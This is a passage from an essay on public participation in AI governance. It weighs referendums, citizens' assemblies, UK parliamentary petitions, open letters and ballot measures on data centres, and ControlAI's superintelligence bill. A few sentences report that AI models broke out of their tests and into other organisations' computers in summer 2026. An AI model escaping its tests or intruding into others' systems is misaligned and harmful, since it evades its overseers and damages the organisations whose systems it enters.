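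Both tendencies would make voters favour slowing AI whether or not it was dangerous. In Page's arithmetic, all the guesses would be on the same side of the truth, so adding more voters wouldn't help. Caplan's method is hard to apply here, though, because he used economists as the standard of correctness, and experts disagree too widely about the chance that advanced AI escapes control to serve as one.

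Caplan's argument about incentives also depends on how many people share the decision. Someone who casts one of 150 million votes has almost no reason to study recursive self-improvement. Someone who holds one of 100 seats in an assembly, and is paid to spend several weekends questioning engineers, has real influence over the result and the time to learn. His objection is therefore strong against a referendum on the wait but weak against a panel. It barely applies to consultation, since officials can ignore comments that get the facts wrong.

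The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. He proposes experiments with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version gives extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. But somebody has to write the test, and parties would fight to control it. Political knowledge also correlates with income and education, so an electorate weighted toward the knowledgeable would have somewhat different interests from the public as a whole.

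Brennan's jury comparison applies at least as strongly to the present arrangement as to a popular vote. No court would accept a juror who stood to gain from the verdict, yet the companies racing to build a new model decide when the previous one is ready to help. The comparison is a good argument for having a competent body with no stake in the outcome, rather than a popular vote, decide individual cases such as whether one model should wait longer. That body can still hear the public and explain its decisions.

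In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann accepts that democracies move slowly and often ignore expertise, but argues that control by corporate boards is worse and that the remedy is to strengthen journalism and activist groups. She says the belief that democratic control is impossible is self-fulfilling, because a passive public leaves power where it is. Her comparison omits government agencies that answer to elected politicians, an option that many people who distrust both referendums and corporate boards would choose.

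### What those harmed know and what frightens everyone else

Experience can give people knowledge that experts lack. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government banned the sale of sheep there and expected to lift the ban in three weeks, because its scientists believed, based on clay soils, that the soil would soon lock the caesium away. But grass in the peaty uplands kept absorbing caesium, and some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had ignored what farmers knew about local land and grazing.

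Parents whose children confided in a chatbot are in a similar position. They may know how the conversations developed and what warning signs a company's tests would miss. The argument is much weaker for the 60-to-90-day wait, because almost nobody outside the developer has used the model. The people with relevant experience are the developer's staff, outside evaluators and the organisations whose systems AI models broke into in July. Their evidence is worth hearing, but experience of harm doesn't by itself make someone the right person to decide.

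Vivid harms can also mislead people. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein described probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome is and lose sight of how likely it is. He cited an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which participants said what they would pay to avoid an electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a $20 fine, the medians at the same probabilities were $1 and $18.

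This could distort judgement about AI in either direction. A noisy data centre or a teenager's death is easier to picture than a model speeding up the work on its successor, so public pressure might ignore the danger that the wait addresses. A striking story of human extinction might also draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Anger may distort judgement further, since in some experiments it made people's estimates of danger lower.

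Sunstein wanted governments to respond to people's values without adopting their factual mistakes, and he relied on cost-benefit analysis as a check. Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 2006 that values and factual mistakes are hard to separate. They argued that people's sense of what is dangerous often expresses a view about how society should work, so an expert who corrects an apparent mistake may be overruling a value. For example, someone who fears AI because a few companies control it is not necessarily making a factual mistake.

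Sunstein's book also gives more support to the wait than his critics or admirers might expect. For potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, he accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that permits costly precautions. His warnings about fear apply most to a binding vote soon after an alarming incident and less to a consultation. Requiring officials to answer a consultation is close to what he recommended, because they would have to compare the public's fears with the numbers and defend their conclusion.

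### Moral panic and the duty of representatives

Some opponents think the public's concern about AI in 2026 deserves no response. In a column for the conservative site Townhall, Josh Hammer called it a moral panic that AI executives had fanned, and compared it to the Salem witch trials. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term "moral panic" in 1972 for episodes such as the British alarm over fights between Mods and Rockers, in which press and officials treated a modest problem as a threat to society. Hammer's evidence is how quickly opinion changed. In December 2025 Americans were divided roughly evenly over data centres, and nine months later most saw some potential for AI to destroy humanity.

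The comparison is shaky because those two polls asked about different things. Opinion can also change quickly because people have learned something, and that summer AI models had broken out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. Calling a reaction a panic implies that it exceeds the danger, which requires some estimate of the danger, and Hammer gives none. His better point is that eugenics and bans on interracial marriage once had broad public support. Majorities can be wrong about facts and about justice, which is a reason to limit what a vote can do, though Hammer accepts that some AI rules are necessary.

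Hammer argues for leadership instead and appeals to Edmund Burke, who won a seat in Parliament for Bristol in 1774. Henry Cruger, another of the city's new members, had promised voters that he would follow their instructions, but Burke told them that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". His main reason was that members of Parliament hear the arguments before they decide, whereas instructions from voters 300 miles away settle the matter before the discussion has begun.

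Burke's argument is a good objection to letting people who have heard little except advertising hold a binding vote on the wait. But Burke also favoured listening to the public and, in practice, answering it. In the same speech, he said that constituents' wishes should carry great weight with their representative, and he told his constituents in person why he might refuse them.

The best reply to Burke is that modern representatives may not be exercising independent judgement. Lin cites research by the political scientists Martin Gilens, Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who found that US policy favours industry and the highest earners and responds poorly to the working and middle classes. She adds that legislators often don't understand a fast-moving technology. A citizens' assembly meets Burke's condition, since its members hear the evidence before they decide. But voters can't hold those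 members accountable at the next election, as they could Burke, who withdrew from the 1780 contest in Bristol when it became clear that he would lose.

Relying on representatives does not always produce the cautious middle course that Burke's admirers have in mind. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar rejected Amodei's proposal as too weak and renewed his and Senator Sanders's call for a ban on superintelligence. A citizens' assembly that heard the evidence might recommend a shorter, longer or permanent wait.

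### Speed, secrecy and borders

The US government can make decisions about AI models quickly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models over "undefined national security concerns", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports.

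There are sound reasons to keep the public out of an urgent decision about one model. An assembly cannot meet within 90 minutes, and officials who explain exactly why a model is dangerous may be telling an attacker how to use it. These reasons have little to do with the general rule, which Congress can debate openly and without hurry. A rule that makes the developer hold a model back unless somebody acts also reduces the need for speed, because the time pressure then falls on whoever wants to use the model.

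An agency that must keep its reasons secret at first could still publish a summary of them once the danger had passed, and let a court or cleared inspectors read the rest. Because the government gave no specifics in June, outsiders could not tell whether its order was well founded or arbitrary.

National borders are a harder problem. Many advocates of public input rely on the all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision should have some influence over it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that applying the principle consistently would give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything. An American rule on self-improving AI would affect people in Nairobi and Seoul who have no vote in American elections. Lin treats the principle as an aspiration, which is reasonable but leaves open who should vote.

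Other governments may also distrust an American wait or take advantage of it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has voiced concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated effort to keep it from catching up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports that he puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If Chinese developers carried on, a single 90-day wait could erase up to a quarter of a 12-month lead, or half of a six-month one. American voters may accept that loss, but they would also be accepting it for allies who had no part in the choice.

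The present arrangement doesn't give those allies a vote either, so the objection doesn't justify leaving the decision to companies. It does show that people abroad can have only some kinds of input. Hearing from them is easy, and Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang have proposed a global citizens' assembly on AI. Any government can also publish a reply to them. But they can't make the decision, because no global public has the legal power to bind a company in California.

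The nearest existing body is the United Nations' Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 scientists and a mandate from all 193 member states, and which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The panel can give every country the same evidence about what a delay would achieve, but it has no authority to impose one.

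### Industry influence and regulatory capture

Critics of industry often argue that citizens are needed to counterbalance the companies. Some defenders of free markets also distrust the companies but reach a different conclusion. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects remarks in which he described the company's strategy as "based on fear-mongering" and compared a proposed testing body to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down by themselves if they wished, and to stop asking for a suspension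 of competition law "so you can form a cartel".

The economist George Stigler stated the classic version of this suspicion in 1971, when he argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The wait doesn't fit that pattern well, because it applies to companies with frontier models and places no burden on start-ups. A capture theorist could reply that it would keep the leading companies in their current order, or that an agency set up to enforce it would later regulate smaller firms too. Freedom Bunker quotes a related complaint from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, that such rules let established companies "close the club" behind them.

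Amodei's other positions are evidence against a simple case of regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company trying to shield itself would normally want protection from both stricter state laws and liability. But whoever drafts a proposal also chooses what it leaves out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who would audit the companies' risk reports and judge whether they were good enough. He complains that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a different one as its real policy.

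Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of an approval process. This would give citizens more power than it may appear to, since liability cases in the United States are often decided by juries, which are small groups of residents, chosen largely by lot, whose verdicts are binding. But liability applies only after somebody has been harmed. That may be enough for a faulty chatbot, since a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Liability is a poor safeguard against a loss of control over AI so severe that no company could pay for the damage.

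He also fears that officials with the power to approve models would use that power to censor them. A fixed wait gives an official little to bargain with, because it ends on schedule regardless of the model's political output. The power to extend the wait is more dangerous, since a developer might agree to unrelated changes to get its model released. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each extension would make such bargains harder to hide.

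Public involvement does not always prevent capture, and it can make capture easier. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers for the extra trade. Angry citizens could similarly help AI companies by demanding a slowdown while the companies write the details. Lin calls a related danger "democracy washing", in which calling a practice democratic shields it from scrutiny. She asks whether governments and companies will follow a panel's advice only when it suits them. Citizens who only get a hearing cannot stop this, but if the authority has to answer them point by point, they can at least see which of their demands the drafters dropped.

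### Himmelreich's case against broad participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) brings several of these doubts together in five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand has weak foundations, because AI does not need the kind of democratic justification that the demand's advocates assume. That may be true of a company's choice of typeface or a shop's stock-control software. But laws do need such justification, and a legally required wait would use the state's power to stop a company from doing something.

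He also thinks that broad participation duplicates existing institutions. This objection has some merit for data centres, since councils and planning hearings already exist. But no US federal law yet requires a developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one, so public input on that decision would not duplicate anything. Congress could, however, pass such a law without creating any new form of public input.

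Himmelreich objects that participation takes time and money, which creates its own injustice. People with free evenings dominate open meetings, and shift workers may not be able to attend. Paying a small panel chosen by lot reduces the problem, as does asking the panel about one rule rather than every model. His objection remains strong against plans to involve everyone in every decision.

Himmelreich calls participation "morally myopic", meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A panel that spends three weekends on AI risk may well forget patients waiting for a cure. Organisers can invite those patients to give evidence, but someone must still weigh the panel's demands against claims on public money and attention that it never considered. Elected governments are better placed to do that.

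His last objection is that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. If an AI system treats a minority badly, a majority vote may leave the minority no better off. Lin replies that this critic has in mind a democracy of elections and vote-counting, and that his argument has less force against groups that deliberate. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, but allow that the idea may have real drawbacks.

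Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leaving them as they are. For the wait, that would mean focusing on the agency that grants the extensions, which would publish its criteria, hold open hearings on the general rule and give written reasons that a court can review. Someone who accepts all five of his objections can still hold that the agency owes the public an explanation for its decisions.

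## Petitions and open letters

The British government must respond in writing to any petition on Parliament's website that 10,000 British citizens or residents sign. Petitions hosted elsewhere usually do not oblige anyone to act. In the autumn of 2026, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition by the American campaign site Care2, called on Congress to pass a binding AI safety law. It drew 29,455 signatures, but no rule obliges Congress to reply. A British petition on data centres had 28,882 signatures by 22 November, and the government had to answer it.

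### How the British system works

UK Parliament's *How petitions work* explains that a citizen or resident starts a petition by writing a request and finding five supporters. Parliament's staff check it against the site's standards before publishing it. Other citizens and residents can then each sign once, usually over the next six months. At 10,000 signatures the government must respond. At 100,000 the Petitions Committee, a cross-party group of up to 11 backbench MPs, considers the petition for a debate and almost always grants one. The committee can also take evidence, press ministers for action or put a petition with fewer signatures forward for debate.

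The committee's chair explained in PoliticsHome that these debates usually take place in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber. MPs discuss the subject and a minister replies, but MPs don't vote on the petitioners' request.

Signature thresholds are political choices. In 2011 the UK government promised debates for petitions with 100,000 signatures, and a year later it added written responses at 10,000, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. The Scottish Parliament's committee considers valid petitions however few people sign. Katherine Jones, acting for the charity Action to Protect Rural Scotland, asked the Scottish Parliament to pause the largest data centres until the government had assessed their effects. The committee took up her petition in July 2026. It has 17,469 signatures, which at Westminster would be enough for a written response but not a debate.

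The Westminster standards exclude some AI grievances, because a petition must ask the government or the House of Commons to do something specific that is within its power. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit one of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Petitioners could not have used Parliament's site to demand that Anthropic hand the model over, because the rules don't allow requests about organisations outside government. They could have asked for a law making such tests compulsory, which is probably the better request because it would cover every developer.

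UK Parliament staff also reject local requests. When someone petitioned against a 160-acre data centre campus, staff rejected the petition and suggested signing a national one to ban all new AI data centres. They directed supporters of a near-duplicate petition to the same national one. This stops dozens of similar petitions from splitting signatures, but some signatures for the national ban may come from people who only wanted to stop one data centre.

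### What the government answered

Robert Pownall's petition *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asked for a national consultation that would consider restricting, pausing or halting construction. Parliament published it as petition 783905 on 26 October 2026. On 28 November, Orwell (2026) reported in *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres* that the government had refused.

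The government explained its reasoning more fully in its replies to two similar petitions. *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, which has 44,825 signatures, called for a halt to approvals of data centres and large battery sites outside the government's designated AI Growth Zones. Its creator, Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin, is a councillor in Devon, where a company plans a £13 billion data centre campus. Rebekah Lidstone's petition, *Ban the construction of new AI data centres*, called for a stop even to data centres with planning approval, and 14,060 people signed it.

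In both cases the government said that data centres were essential to the economy and that the planning system already took account of noise, water and wildlife. It also had to correct inaccuracies in its first reply to Cottle-Hunkin, and the petition page shows both versions, so critics can check them.

But the government's duty to answer petitions is weak. Cottle-Hunkin had asked for a compulsory investigation into the financing of every proposal. The government said it had no plans for one and pointed to its existing powers over acquisitions that threaten national security. It didn't explain why checking every project would be a bad idea. No court or committee makes a department deal with each demand, so petitioners are owed somewhat less than the reasoned answer that US agencies owe to people who comment on their rules.

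The reply to Lidstone did point petitioners to a consultation where they could still have some influence. It runs until 8 January 2027 and covers the policy ministers will use to judge the largest data centre projects. This is much narrower than Pownall's question, because people can comment on how the government should assess a large project, but the government has already decided that building will continue. According to Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*, growth minister Dan Tomlinson called data centres "essential infrastructure" in November but said developers would have to invest in local communities and create jobs to receive government support.

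A petition more directly about AI safety drew far fewer signatures. Andy Bailey's *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons* asked Britain to support a treaty that would keep humans in control of every use of force. Parliament published it as petition 782836 on 16 October, and it had 212 signatures by early November.

Bailey's petition runs until April 2027, but the UN meeting he wanted to influence took place in November, so even a popular petition might have brought a reply too late to matter. On 21 November governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The negotiations went ahead with little support from British petitioners, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how important a subject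 is or whether governments will act on it.

### How many petitions succeed, and how fast

Most petitions fail quickly. In "Rapid rise and decay in petition signing" (2017), Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions to the British government and 1,800 to the White House, hour by hour. More than 99% of the British petitions never reached 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1% reached 100,000. The researchers treated signing as a process in which existing signers bring in new ones. In Britain, this effect had almost vanished after ten hours. They concluded that a petition's fate is virtually set after a day or two.

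Those figures come from an earlier version of the British site, and success now seems more common. In April 2024, an unofficial tracker that ranks petitions by number of signatures placed Kirby (2022) 1,857th of all time, with 11,532 signatures, and Egan (2021) 264th, with 110,275. In 2026, *Limit the percentage of computer parts AI companies can buy* (Mould, 2026) ranked 35,135th, with 33 signatures. Because the dates differ, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about one petition in 20 passes 10,000 signatures and fewer than one in 100 passes 100,000.

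Cottle-Hunkin's petition fits the pattern of a fast start. It gained 4,000 signatures on its first day, according to The Post, and had more than 7,500 within its first week, according to Data Centre Review's *Petition calls for moratorium on data centres, BESS outside AI Growth Zones*. Pownall's had only 23 signatures a day after publication, but then gained more than 1,000 a day on average for nearly four weeks. A campaign group with a large mailing list, or a well-timed news story, can revive a petition that the researchers' model would have predicted to fail. A petition's total therefore partly measures how good its organisers are at reaching people.

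It is much easier to count the petitions that reach a threshold than the ones that change a policy. In April 2026 UK Parliament listed 282 petitions that had received a government response and 20 that were waiting for one. The list does not show how many of the responses changed anything, and petitioners often ask for things that other people are already working on. For example, a petition to decriminalise abortion had 103,653 signatures when it closed in May 2025, according to UK Parliament. MPs debated it on 2 June and voted on 17 June to stop prosecuting women for ending their own pregnancies. But campaigners and MPs had been preparing that vote for years, so it would very likely have happened without the petition.

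A few petitions had clearer effects. In 2007 about 1.8 million people signed a petition on the Downing Street website against charging drivers by the mile, and ministers afterwards shelved the national scheme. The petition worked mainly by showing ministers that they could lose votes. A petition for more research into brain tumours led to the Petitions Committee's first inquiry in 2015 and 2016. The government promised £40 million in 2018, but a group of MPs found in 2023 that only about £15 million had reached researchers. In the United States, 114,000 people asked the White House in 2013 to let them unlock their mobile phones for use on other networks, and Congress made it legal the next year.

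In 2019 more than six million people signed the biggest British petition, which asked the government to cancel Brexit. The government refused, MPs debated the petition, and Britain left the EU the following January.

Besides attracting many signatures, these successful petitions asked for simple changes that a government could make alone, such as scrapping a road charge or legalising phone unlocking. Safety questions about frontier AI are rarely that simple or within one government's control. A British petition could plausibly win compulsory testing of models sold in Britain, since a law could require it, but it couldn't make an American company slow its research.

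### What a signature count leaves out

A petition counts only the people who support it. Those who disagree can ignore it or start a rival petition. In early 2017, about 1.86 million people signed a petition against a state visit to the UK by President Trump, and about 318,000 signed one in favour. A YouGov poll at the time found that 49% of the public wanted the visit to go ahead and 36% wanted the government to cancel it. People who felt strongly were much more likely to sign, and in this case most of them were on the less popular side.

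The 28,882 people who signed Pownall's petition are about one in 1,900 British adults. Most of the rest have probably never heard of it, so their not signing doesn't mean they disagree. In the United States, polls found majorities against local data centres. Some British opposition may be just as broad, but establishing that requires polling.

Campaigners sometimes cite the geographic spread of signatures to suggest wider support. When Cottle-Hunkin's petition had about 25,000 signatures, she announced that they came from every constituency in the country, an average of fewer than 40 per constituency. Kirby's petition, with less than half as many signatures, had them from 643 of the 650 constituencies. Almost any petition that reaches 10,000 signatures will have some from nearly every constituency. According to the unofficial tracker, the site also doesn't check postcodes, so the constituency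 figures are approximate.

Signing a petition also doesn't let people compare options, though Pownall's petition called for a government process that would. Someone who wants data centres to pay for their own power stations and someone who wants none built might both have signed Cottle-Hunkin's, and neither had to say how many jobs or how much computing capacity they would give up. The three data centre petitions have nearly 88,000 signatures in total, but many people may have signed more than one, and each petition called for something different.

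A signature reliably shows only that somebody cared enough to spend a minute on it. On a neglected subject, that can still be useful because it gives MPs evidence that constituents have noticed, and the government's reply puts its position on record. Organisers may also gain a list of supporters to contact again.

### Letters that depend on who signs

Open letters depend more on who signs them than on how many people do. A minister may ignore 30,000 strangers but find it harder to ignore a Nobel laureate or a company's own engineers. Earlier appeals by scientists had very different results. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues on the atomic bomb project asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making public the terms of surrender. Officials held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it. In 1974 a group of leading molecular biologists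 published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Those colleagues could stop without anyone's permission, and laboratories around the world complied.

Open letters about AI have mostly asked governments or rival companies to act. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer paused. The organisers also had to remove names that pranksters had added, including Xi Jinping's.

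In October 2025 the same institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The buy-in condition would give the public a veto, but the statement didn't explain how to measure buy-in, or in which countries.

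No government adopted the ban, but the statement gave sympathetic politicians something to cite. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, used it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to argue that Britain should lead negotiations for an international agreement. The article, which appeared in a specialist publication before an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, reached people at the summit. This is a fairly typical way for an open letter with famous signatories to reach policymakers.

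"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' letter of July 2026, had less famous signatories with more relevant knowledge. More than 1,100 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed it, according to Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to check that a rival has slowed too, rather than a slowdown itself, which made it easier for people who disagree about a pause to sign.

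The letter was more credible because its signatories were asking for limits on their own employers. But they were a small share of the workforce at companies that include Google and Meta, and their colleagues may well disagree. Engadget's writer doubted that the letter would achieve much, because the companies had already spent billions on the race and the US government disliked international cooperation. Six weeks later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all publicly supported a slowdown. The letter may have shown them that their staff would welcome one, but Jacob Coxon's resignation and the summer's security failures happened in the same period, so it's impossible to say how much the letter mattered. Congress had still passed no law on the subject.

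A statement of 18 November 2026, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy group, described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision that February to drop a commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

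The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. That range drew attention, but it makes the statement harder to interpret. Some signatories probably thought Anthropic was reckless, while others may have resented its warnings, and they could all endorse the statement without agreeing on a remedy. The statement's most immediate audience was investors, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may care about a company's reputation even when regulators have no power to act on it.

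These letters have the same weakness as petitions, because people can only sign or not sign. A list of distinguished signatories is also even weaker evidence of public opinion than a petition. It is useful because of what the signatories know, which varies by subject. An engineer who trains models is a good source on how fast they are improving, but has no special authority on how much risk everyone else should accept.

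### From a campaign's draft to a bill

Some campaigners draft legislation instead of collecting signatures. ControlAI, the group behind Britain's proposed ban on superintelligence, spent much of its effort on private meetings with lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI described cold-emailing parliamentarians and finding that very few were up to date on the risks. Labour MP Alex Sobel later wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

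ControlAI also drafted a complete bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban anyone from developing superintelligence in Britain and let the government monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build it. Breaking the ban would be a crime punishable by a large fine or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

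The most difficult part of the bill is its definition. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities (Mondaq, 2026). A developer may not find out whether a system has this ability until after building it, so the powers over precursors are likely to matter more than the ban. Those powers raise questions that slogans leave out, such as which chips, training runs or research the government should be able to stop, and on what evidence.

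Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support it the same day but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

In their letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham three days later, the more than 70 MPs and peers who backed the bill also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of several parties. The list was impressive for a subject most politicians had avoided, but it included only about one in 20 members of the two houses. The government again said the bill was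 the wrong approach. It also rejected a proposal from members of the House of Lords for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. The Commons debates backbench bills on a few Fridays each session, and bills from MPs who won places in an annual ballot take priority. When time runs out, a single MP can block an undebated bill by shouting "object". Without government support, a Ten Minute Rule bill rarely gets further, and MPs mostly use them to publicise a subject and put pressure on ministers. Sobel's bill was still a proposal at the end of the month.

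The campaigners did see progress on their other request. On 30 November, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This proposal is much weaker than a ban on superintelligence, and the government might have chosen the subject even without the campaign. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, Business Quarter reported in December.

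The American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than Sobel's. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Campaigners in neither country could force a national vote on the question, though in about half of American states they could have tried to put a measure on the ballot by collecting enough signatures.

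## Referendums and ballot measures, from nuclear power to data centres

In the summer of 2026, a residents' group called Ottawa United collected signatures for a local law against large data centres in Ottawa, Kansas, a city of about 13,000 people. It needed 658 valid signatures, equal to 40% of the turnout at the last regular city election, according to KSHB's *Ottawa ballot petition seeks ordinance to ban future data center developments*. The city commission would then have 20 days to pass the law or let residents vote on it. The commission did neither, so two residents sued, and a judge put the question on the November ballot. The law passed with 72% of the vote, O'Shea Becker reported in *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*.

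### How a question reaches the ballot

Americans call a measure like Ottawa's an initiative, because citizens write the law and collect signatures to force a vote on it. They use "referendum" for a vote on whether to keep a law that elected officials have already passed. Governments can also put a question on the ballot, as Monterey Park's council did with its data centre ban. Most of these votes bind the government, but some are advisory, so officials can legally ignore them.

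Few initiatives get as far as a vote. Ballotpedia's *Proposed state ballot measures that did not appear on the ballot, 2026* counts an average of 810 statewide citizen proposals per general election cycle between 2010 and 2024, of which about 6% qualified. A campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio needed about 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of the state's counties by 1 July, according to Ohio State University's Farm Office (2026), and missed the 2026 ballot. Local campaigns need far fewer signatures, but officials may misstate the number. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, officials first told organisers that 155 would be enough. The organisers had 192 valid signatures when they learned that the city's charter required 212. With hours left, they collected more and finished with 229, one of them recalled in Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

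Officials and courts can also keep a measure off the ballot. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk threw out about 2,800 signatures because the petition sheets lacked legal descriptions of the land, and in Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a tax break for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed ordinance rather than let residents vote on it, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

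At least three Kansas cities sued residents over their petitions, according to KCUR's *Kansans fear impacts of data centers despite promise of economic benefits* (2026). In Edgerton, the developer joined the city's case against two women. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in September because it violated the women's rights to free speech and assembly, but she left open whether their petition could go to a vote, Scripps News' *In Kansas, a data center backlash is uniting voters* reports. In Ottawa, in-person voting started the day before a court hearing on whether Kansas law allowed the measure, according to O'Shea Becker's *Ottawa data center question is on the ballot and in court*. If the judge had ruled against the measure, those votes would not have counted.

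Initiative campaigns often use text written by others. Lawyers at Conserve Ohio, a campaign against data centres, drafted the Upper Sandusky measure. The organiser of a similar petition in Mandan, North Dakota, said her group had looked for communities whose petitions had survived without a big legal challenge, according to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026). But officials may write the description that voters see on the ballot. Michael Swartz, who led a campaign for tighter reviews of big projects in Harwood, North Dakota, said of the town's wording that "even I would've voted no", The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports.

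### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

By 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna, but its politicians disagreed about switching it on. The conservative People's Party had withdrawn its support the year before, while the governing Social Democrats still backed the plant. The Social Democrats' own youth organisation proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. In July parliament passed a law allowing the plant to start, and in the referendum voters decided whether that law should take effect.

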